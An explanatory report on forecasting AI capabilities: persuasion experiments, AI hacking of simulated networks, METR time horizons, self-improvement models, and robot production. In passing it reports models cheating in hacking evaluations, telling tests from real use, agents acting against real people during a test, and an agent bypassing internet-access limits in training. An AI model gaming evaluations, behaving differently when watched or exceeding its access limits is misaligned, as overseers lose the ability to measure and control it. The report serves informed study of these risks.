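*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gave models the same briefings and options that people had received in earlier crisis exercises. It measured how closely the models' decisions resembled the human ones, so its scores can't be used to judge strategic skill. A model that was a better strategist than those people would score badly for disagreeing with them.

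The simulations are more useful as a warning to governments that want advice from a language model. A model that seems cautious in one scenario may recommend a nuclear strike in another, and testers could easily miss this if none of their scenarios include a deadline.

### Persuasion

The best evidence about persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the University of Oxford, two other universities and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. The study included four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion.

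In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with a person or an AI system, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. To isolate the effect of persuasion, the researchers compared the results with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral.

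The human side had several advantages. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals they expected to argue best, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

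| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI was more persuasive than every human group, and no individual persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as AI's. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people.

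Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Coaching reduced the AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1, in an analysis that compared each group with the AI from the same experiment. The debaters' own improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

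Limiting the AI to roughly human length and speed worked much better, eliminating its lead over the coached debaters. It normally wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. Under the limits, the number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, that number correlated closely with persuasiveness.

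The AI won mainly by making far more claims than a person can type, and it didn't need unusual insight into its listeners. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and people seemed largely unable to tell them apart. Its operator can also have it hold thousands of these conversations at once, which no human debater can do.

In the fourth experiment, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised funds for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

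Five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect on participants had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

In these results, AI is superhuman, or close to it, at one kind of persuasion, a written chat between strangers with a paid participant who stays to the end. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test salespeople, politicians or professional negotiators, who might do better. A friend or family doctor has trust that a stranger lacks, and a face-to-face conversation might remove AI's advantage in typing speed. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller decision than handing over savings or changing a vote.

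### Forecasting

A strategist has to judge what will happen next, and forecasting tests measure that skill on its own. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems' forecasts with a baseline that superforecasters set in 2024. It uses an adjusted version of the Brier score. The standard score is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over many questions, so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it doesn't.

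Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that superforecasters still led the overall table in early 2026. On questions from prediction markets, their error was about a third smaller than the nearest AI system's. But in a survey the institute published that February, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the baseline by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

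Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake, argues that such a win would mean less than it seems. Its objections draw on superforecasters' responses to the survey. The human baseline comes from one exercise in 2024, and AI systems now answer entirely different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Many questions concern weather, sport or financial data, where quick access to figures can matter more than judgment.

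Developers also submit several systems every two weeks, which raises the chance that one will beat the baseline by luck. If each entry had a 2% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of 50 independent entries would succeed is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A win that lasted over many rounds would be much harder to attribute to luck.

These are fair criticisms of the benchmark, but they don't show that people will stay ahead. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment told the New York Times that machines are by definition backward-looking when data is sparse and conditions are changing. Human forecasters also learn from the past, so his argument doesn't settle whether they will keep their lead. The long-range questions that call for the most judgment could provide better evidence, but their outcomes were not yet known when Good Judgment wrote.

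In 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus. People and AI systems answer the same questions in the tournament, so their scores can be compared directly. But this was one tournament, and luck helps decide who finishes first in a large field. To show that AI is superhuman at forecasting, a system would have to keep beating the best superforecasters, including when they work in teams and update their answers, as they do for clients.

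### Hacking

AISI tests hacking on simulated company networks. One, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and a complete attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts in April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, a month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial site that no earlier model had completed.

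AISI then built Zero Energy, a network with stronger protections and no deliberately planted weaknesses. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat the network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, but two had done so by 1 December.

| Simulated network | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
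| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts for Zero Energy. With only ten attempts per model, the difference between three and six successes on The Last Ones could be luck. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives an earlier count of two for GPT-5.5. But luck cannot plausibly explain the change from no successes to 12 out of 12 on the harder network.

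AI hacking also quickly became faster and cheaper. GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours and $429 to defeat Zero Energy, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI also found that GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run outside its developer's control, got as far on The Last Ones as a leading company's model released less than seven months earlier.

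The simulations were easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Zero Energy's machines had automated protection, but no security staff watched for intruders or responded to them. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the researchers intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. He added that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports.

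Scores on tests like these can be too high or too low. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability, so a success may not always reflect the skill being tested. However, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could leave dangerous abilities undetected. Larger computing budgets also tend to raise scores. The shorter hacking tasks that AISI uses to calculate time horizons have become almost too easy to measure the newest models.

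Whether any of these models is superhuman at hacking remains open. The 20 hours for The Last Ones is an estimate, and an expert who needs that long would still finish, while the best model in those tests failed four times out of ten. The models' practical advantage may be that an attacker can run many copies day and night for a few hundred dollars per successful attack. At that price, a model only as good as a professional could do great harm. AISI has also recorded agents acting against real people and organisations during a test, so the danger isn't confined to simulations.

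### Long campaigns against opponents who fight back

The best results in these tests came from different systems. Ataraxos can't write a message to a voter. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistently persuasive model in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, but it completed only half of the simulated network attack on average. A single system may soon excel at all of these tasks, but it would still have to decide which skills to use, when to use them and what to do if a plan failed. According to Bengio and colleagues, leading systems still have difficulty recovering from basic errors during long tasks.

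Small weaknesses matter more in a long plan. If an AI system has a 90% chance of success at each of ten stages, it completes all ten only about 35% of the time, assuming the stages are independent and it can't retry. A system that can retry will do better, but an alert opponent will look for the weakest stage and attack it.

Outside the games, the AI faced very little active opposition in these tests. People in the persuasion experiments heard only one side, with no rival campaign to answer its claims, and forecasters don't face an opponent who changes world events to prove them wrong. Niemeijer did adapt to Ataraxos, but he was one person and the rules of Stratego limited what he could try. A rival company or government could hire more staff, go to court, change its passwords, or disconnect the machines running the AI.

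A proper test would give an AI system and a strong human team the same money and goal, and set each against professionals who knew an attack was coming. It would have to last for months, and researchers would need to repeat it often enough to separate skill from luck. Nobody has run such a test. It would be very expensive, and for some goals, such as winning an election by any available means, it would be indefensible. Forecasters therefore have to extrapolate from shorter and easier tasks to estimate when AI will plan better than a large organisation.

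## Dates derived from trends and growth models

Forecasters rely mostly on time horizons to extrapolate from short tasks to long ones. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, measures these horizons. Some forecasters extend the trend in METR's measurements. Others build growth models in which AI speeds up its own development, which can produce much earlier dates.

### How METR measures a time horizon

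METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can. They have about five years' experience on average. For most tasks, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's length. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.

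An AI agent then attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times, and software scores most of the results. METR fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes it as a logistic curve based on the logarithm of the human time, which amounts to:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is one half.

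The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works on them. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. The 50% chance of success at the horizon is also an average across tasks. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

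Measuring many models this way gives a trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the method, reported a horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that the best horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

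The ceiling probably comes from a shortage of long tasks. If an agent completes almost every task, too few failures remain to show where its success rate drops to half. METR could add longer tasks, but it would have to pay experts to spend weeks on each one. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo worried that METR would basically have given up measuring horizons by 2027. Nobody could then easily tell whether horizons were still growing steadily or had started growing much faster.

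### Extending the line to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours, or a 2,000-hour year divided by twelve. The number of doublings needed to get there from 16 hours is:

log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4

| Doubling time | Time needed | Date, counting from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | About 10 months | March 2027 |
| Four months | 13.5 months | June 2027 |
| Seven months | 24 months | Spring 2028 |

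The starting value is a lower bound, so the true dates could be earlier. The doubling time matters more, and it depends on the trend line's start date. METR's 89-day figure, from January 2026, covers models since 2024. Poleg, who charts METR's results, gives about 129 days since 2023 and 188 days for the whole series.

Kokotajlo suspected in December 2025 that the faster growth since 2024 was temporary. Companies had rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, and could not keep expanding it that fast once it took up most of their training budget. But newer models stayed on the fast trend, and by April he had cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The evidence up to METR's ceiling therefore supports the first two rows of the table better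 than the third.

METR reports that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But an S-shaped curve also looks exponential in its early part, so the data could not show how long the growth will last or where it might level off.

### What a month-long horizon would leave out

A system with a 50% horizon of one month would still fail at half of month-long tasks. Suppose k in METR's formula is 1, a value chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then have an 80% horizon of four hours and a 99% horizon of under ten minutes. Getting from 50% to 99% reliability on the same tasks would take 6.6 doublings of the horizon, or more than two years at four months each. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks to measure them.

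METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They come with clear instructions and don't require knowing a project's history, so a two-hour task is one that a new freelancer could finish in two hours. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their scores dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for some kind of work is a thousand times shorter than for software, it would take ten doublings to catch up to software's current level, or over three years even if the horizon doubles every four months.

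Nobody has measured what horizon would amount to superhuman strategy. Forecasters haven't settled the threshold even for fully automated coding, which is much closer to METR's tasks. Kokotajlo wondered whether the required 80% horizon was one month or 100 years, a difference of about ten doublings. In April 2026 he reduced his own requirement from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

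The calculation doesn't work for outplanning an organisation. Genewein and colleagues' standard, tens of thousands of experts working for ten years, would come to at least 200 million hours. But METR counts a task as long only if people can't easily divide it into independent pieces, so it treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Much of a large organisation's work is divided in this way. An organisation also has rivals who can change their plans in response to an agent's actions, which a software bug can't do.

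### A model of AI research, from coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project addresses strategy indirectly, by estimating when AI will be able to do AI research. AI that can do this research may soon produce systems that beat people at everything else. The project's model covers five milestones.

| Milestone | Standard |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff |
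| Superhuman AI researcher | Can replace all the company's human researchers as well |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Beats the company's best researcher by twice the gap between its best and median researchers |
| Top-expert AI | At least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | Beats the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

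The first stage ends when the automated coder is developed. The forecasters project how much computing power and human labour the leading company will have, and how much more efficient its software will become. A shortage of chips, money, energy or recruits would slow progress, while AI's help with research would speed it up. The forecasters run many simulations with different values for these inputs to produce a range of dates.

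Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead originally relied on METR's time horizons to decide how capable an automated coder must be. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they admitted that any finite horizon might be the wrong test and added two other measures. One is the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which they prefer, is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

They also give a simple version in which uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's estimates in August 2026 were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The wait is then:

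5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

That points to May 2028. The current uplift is the weakest of the three numbers. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an internal survey, which would cut the wait to 13 months. A METR study found as little as 1.04, which would extend it to about 44 months. METR thought its own result was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff may have overestimated how much their employer's product helps them. Uncertainty about the uplift alone therefore gives a range from September 2027 to the spring of 2030.

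In the second stage, AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning the right lessons from them. Faster coding helps less and less, because researchers still have to wait for computers to run the experiments. The most important unknown for everything that follows is how quickly taste improves. Eli Lifland estimated slower improvement than Kokotajlo did. According to the AI Futures Project, using Lifland's estimate in Kokotajlo's version of the model lengthens the time from automated coder to superintelligence from one year to 1.75 years.

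In the third stage, AI does all the research. Superintelligence follows within months in some simulations, while in others progress fades until the company gets more computing power.

The milestones that would include superhuman strategy are top-expert AI and superintelligence, which the model handles least carefully. The model's own description calls the step from research ability to general ability very rough. A system could be a superb AI researcher and still judge poorly what a rival government will do.

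The ranges are wide even before that step. In December 2025, Lifland's median for the automated coder was mid-2032, with a 10% chance that it would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085. A reader who quoted Kokotajlo's charts in a comment to the AI Futures Project gave his August 2026 range, using coding uplift, as November 2026 to May 2031, with a median of October 2027. Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident and gave the coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035.

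Many of the inputs are guesses, as the authors acknowledge. The December version had 33 inputs, while METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) used eight. The METR model's median for automating more than 99% of AI research was late 2032, and it predicted extremely powerful AI without assuming that AI would have superhuman research taste. A simpler model is easier to check, but it can be wrong for the same reasons as a more complex one if both assume that current trends continue.

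Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, call for institutions with no tie to the AI companies to test influential models like these. These institutions would challenge the models' assumptions and compare their predictions with events. Until then, readers have to rely mainly on the forecasters' checks of their own work.

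### *AI 2027* and its authors' grades

The best-known of those checks concerns *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story about how superhuman AI might arrive, centred on a fictional company called OpenBrain. It has two endings, one in which the race between developers continues and one in which it slows down.

Many readers took the title of *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. The authors later added that 2027 was their single most likely year when they published, while their medians were somewhat later. A median can be later than the most likely year because AI could arrive decades after that year but only a couple of years before it. On the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's timeline had matched Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. He thought a specific story could be useful even if events were unlikely to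 follow it exactly.

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August, it raised its estimate to 70% to 90%. It says that at a steady 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

The group thought its section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", had been very accurate. It had also predicted that China's best models would be about six months behind OpenBrain's, and a later analysis found a gap of about seven months. But the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, as the scenario had predicted. AI was also far less prominent in the public's mind than predicted, according to the survey the group had chosen to measure this.

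The group graded its own predictions, and it says that the percentage depends on which measures it includes and how it combines them. In August it dropped some older predictions from the calculation. The exercise is still more demanding than what most forecasters attempt, because a detailed story can fail in many visible ways. The grades are good evidence that the group foresaw the rise of AI coding, but they don't yet provide much evidence about the later chapters, in which AI takes over research, because those events haven't happened.

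### When AI research feeds on itself

Those later chapters depend on recursive self-improvement, which accelerates only if each gain in AI's research ability outweighs the rising difficulty of finding the next idea. If the difficulty rises faster than the ability, each advance takes longer than the last.

The AI Futures Project summarises the contest in one number, b, which is the time each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes divided by the time the previous doubling took. The table shows how much b matters if the first doubling takes a year.

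| Value of b | Length of the first three doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12, 8.4 and 5.9 months | 3.2 years |
| 1.0 | 12, 12 and 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 12, 14.4 and 17.3 months | 26 years |

With b at 0.7, even an infinite series of doublings would in theory take only 3.3 years. Some physical limit would stop the doublings first, but AI might be far beyond human ability by then.

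The calculations behind *AI 2027* used about 0.7. When the group rebuilt its model in December 2025, its median with Lifland's estimates was 1.2. That figure assumes that only research taste improves. More computing power or better coding would speed up progress. Successive doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they sped up at least as much as in *AI 2027*. So at that point, the forecasters best known for predicting an intelligence explosion did not expect better research taste alone to sustain one.

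Experiments are the hardest limit to overcome. Suppose a project needs six months of coding followed by six months of running experiments. If AI did all the coding instantly, the project would still take six months, only twice as fast as before. Larger gains would need better choices about which experiments to run, or more computing power, which takes chips, buildings and electricity. Lifland expects companies with plenty of AI labour to shift to research that needs less computing, which would ease the limit but not remove it.

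Some steps also have to happen one after another. A better training method doesn't improve an AI system until the company trains a system with it, and the forecasters slowed their model slightly in August 2026 to allow for this. Halstead also allowed for delays that an idealised model might miss, by making the progress from automated coder to top-expert AI take at least six months in a quarter of his simulations.

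### Evidence from inside Anthropic

The best evidence on whether the loop has started comes from Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks there in the autumn of 2026 and gave their conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on its own index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

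METR guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Progress was 90% faster than before, and 80% of that increase is 72%, so AI's help alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its former level. METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used to train models.

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a far higher figure, saying the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Even if the answers were accurate, the company could be moving only twice as fast, because its researchers still share a limited supply of computers for experiments.

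Anthropic has also used its own models to rate how independently its AI works. By these ratings, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should rethink their longer timelines once AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. On these figures, Anthropic was about halfway to that threshold. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

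There are several reasons to doubt that the pace of progress has doubled. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores give 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other developers' models gives 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement in messier work. METR also thinks that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

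The apparent trend also depends on which AI models are included. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at publicly released models could argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and no lasting acceleration. The internal models undermine that argument, but the public can't test them.

Outsiders can't check the most important evidence either, because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts by saying the details would help other developers go faster. He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to verify, in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). One critic of intelligence-explosion scenarios wrote that the report "is missing too much", according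 to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. It said it was not confident in this conclusion and that its view of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the visit. The report is good evidence that AI already speeds up AI research noticeably at one company, but much weaker evidence that the speed-up will keep growing.

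### The dates after METR's report

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report that every author now thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They used several methods to estimate this date. They put the chance of top-expert AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
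|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how independently AI works | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only simulations in which AI makes progress 1.7 times faster in November 2026 | February 2027 |

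The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods depend on data from one company, Anthropic. If its index or staff surveys overstate the speed-up, several of the dates will be too early.

The February 2027 date is also questionable because the forecasters derived it only from simulations that contained a speed-up as large as the one METR's figures imply. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, gave such a speed-up less than a 4% chance. Selecting simulations this way is a legitimate use of new evidence only if the model's structure is right, and the forecasters think some part of it was wrong. The date moves later if they keep only the simulations that also match their estimate of a 1.2 speed-up in May 2026.

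Their medians have moved a long way before. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo's as 2028 in April 2025, the end of 2029 that August and December 2030 in January 2026. By August 2026 his median for top-expert AI was back to November 2028, according to the same reader's comment. A date that moves by two or three years within a year is a poor basis for plans, even though it is good practice to change a forecast when the evidence changes.

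Others who took METR's report seriously were more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50% and warns against expecting superintelligence that year. He adds that small differences in how fast growth accelerates can shift the date considerably.

### Forecasts that assume full speed

All these dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible, and its November update assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown.

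Developers slowed training in 2026. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until the end of the month. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after one of its agents bypassed limits on internet access during training, OpenAI announced a broader pause that covered training its most capable models to use tools.

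Pauses of a few weeks hardly change a forecast measured in years. OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra ready for AISI's hacking tests by 1 December. But the pauses show that a company will interrupt training when its own agents cause trouble, and more capable agents could cause worse trouble. If companies pause often enough, forecasts that assume full-speed development will give dates that are too early.

A coordinated slowdown would matter more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one in September, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and President Trump opposed it. Suppose a forecaster sees a 50% chance of top-expert AI before 2028 if development continues at full speed, and a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule that out. Her overall probability of top-expert AI before 2028 is then 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%.

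Kokotajlo suspects that the later AI automates research, the faster it will then improve, because companies will have more computing power by then. A pause that covered only training and let companies keep building data centres could therefore delay superintelligence but leave people less time to react once AI took over the research.

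## Forecasts for robots that can do general physical work

Companies can't copy robots the way they copy software, because a factory has to build each body. Robots also need practice with real objects. Forecasts for robots therefore tend to be later than forecasts for software.

### Production and use in 2025

Manufacturers built more than 20,000 humanoid robots in 2025, up from fewer than 2,000 in 2024, according to Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025, but commercial deployments remain limited* (2026). Chinese companies made over 90% of them. The vast majority went to research, data collection and entertainment.

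About 10% of the robots, or roughly 2,000, went into real-world jobs. A heading in the firm's summary says real-world use rose by just 10%, but the text below it says use rose from dozens of robots in 2024. A rise from dozens to roughly 2,000 would mean that use grew faster than production. Most of the projects were small trials that depended on subsidies, strategic investors or suppliers, and most had not got past short demonstrations, so the number of robots at work overstates how much useful work they did.

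*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research institute Epoch AI, gives a lower estimate of about 16,000 humanoids for 2025. Denain and Rivière found that production had been doubling every six months. At that pace, factories would be making about 75 million a year by 2031. They don't trust this extrapolation, because most current buyers want a robot for research or marketing, and selling millions would require robots that do enough useful work to justify their cost.

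### Six bottlenecks

Training data is the bottleneck that most distinguishes robotics from software. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but nobody had recorded how hard a hand presses when pushing a plug into a socket. Companies must collect this data by guiding robots through tasks, or generate it in simulators that may model friction and crumpled cloth inaccurately. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) forecasts that the pace of progress will depend on the supply of high-quality data and on how well developers combine it with simulation.

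Robots transfer poorly to new objects, places and tasks because they have too little training data. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, consider this the main obstacle to wider use. The company Physical Intelligence collected under nine hours of task-specific data for most of a set of difficult chores, and its robots succeeded about 52% of the time. One robot unlocked a door with a key, but the company didn't show it opening any other door. Results for folding laundry and tidying are more encouraging, because the company's robots have done both in unfamiliar homes.

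Hands are difficult partly because fingers block the cameras' view of whatever the robot is holding. Without a sense of touch, a robot can't easily tell that a key has slipped. The robot that unlocked the door had no force sensors and took about five times as long as a person. Better hands also need more parts. Tesla's current Optimus robot has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and Denain and Rivière estimate that hands this complex could at least triple the number of precision gearboxes per robot.

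Reliability matters because small error rates add up over a working day. A humanoid robot from Figure sorted packages for an hour with a claimed accuracy of 95%. At 1,000 packages a day, that would mean 50 mistakes. Commercial warehouse robots succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%, which would mean one to ten mistakes a day, but they do simpler jobs in spaces that engineers have arranged for them. Rivière and Denain think a home robot could sell widely if it did laundry and cleaning with over 90% reliability and didn't need retraining whenever its owner bought new pans.

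A slow robot can partly make up for its speed by working longer hours, but its battery limits those hours. Figure's robot was about four times slower than an average worker, so in 20 hours it would do what a person does in five. If it had to spend half of each day charging, it would do only what a person does in three. A bigger battery adds weight, so the joints have to work harder and use up some of the extra energy. Interact Analysis lists poor endurance among the main technical problems. The world already makes about 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries a year, so battery supply is not one of the main problems.

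Interact Analysis also considers the lack of established safety standards a key barrier to using humanoids around people. A factory can put a robot arm behind a fence and cut its power if someone enters, but a two-legged robot may fall on the person if it loses power. Evidence of safety also takes time to gather. If a regulator wanted 95% confidence that a robot seriously injures someone less than once in a million hours, the maker would need about three million hours of operation without such an injury. A fleet of 1,000 robots working 20 hours a day could reach that total in 150 days, but a fleet of 100 would need about four years.

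Even after developing a safe and capable robot, companies would need to build factories to produce it in large numbers. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

Precision gearboxes are the scarcest components. Robots use more than one type, including planetary gearboxes, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year. At six per humanoid, that is enough for about 500,000 robots if no one else buys any. Gearboxes don't require the extreme precision of computer chips, though, so suppliers can expand production fairly quickly.

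Denain and Rivière combine these limits in a scenario in which robots suddenly become very useful at the end of 2027. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, that 5 to 10 million is plausible, and that more than 15 million would take unusual luck. The scenario assumes that the robots are good enough, so these figures estimate only what factories could produce.

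### Dates from forecasters, analysts and banks

No forecast in the table below gives a date for a robot that can do nearly all physical work. Each predicts either a narrower event or the number of robots.

| Source | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Metaculus, 112 forecasters, July 2026 | 74% chance that a general-purpose robot that learns new tasks from video will cost under $20,000 before 2030 |
| Metaculus, 19 forecasters, June 2026 | Robots on sale can build a personal computer unaided by August 2030 |
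| Interact Analysis | Large-scale commercial use takes off after 2032 |
| Brooks | Dexterous robot hands become generally available between 2030 and 2040 |
| Morgan Stanley | More than 1 billion humanoids in use by 2050 |
| Bank of America | 3 billion humanoids by 2060 |

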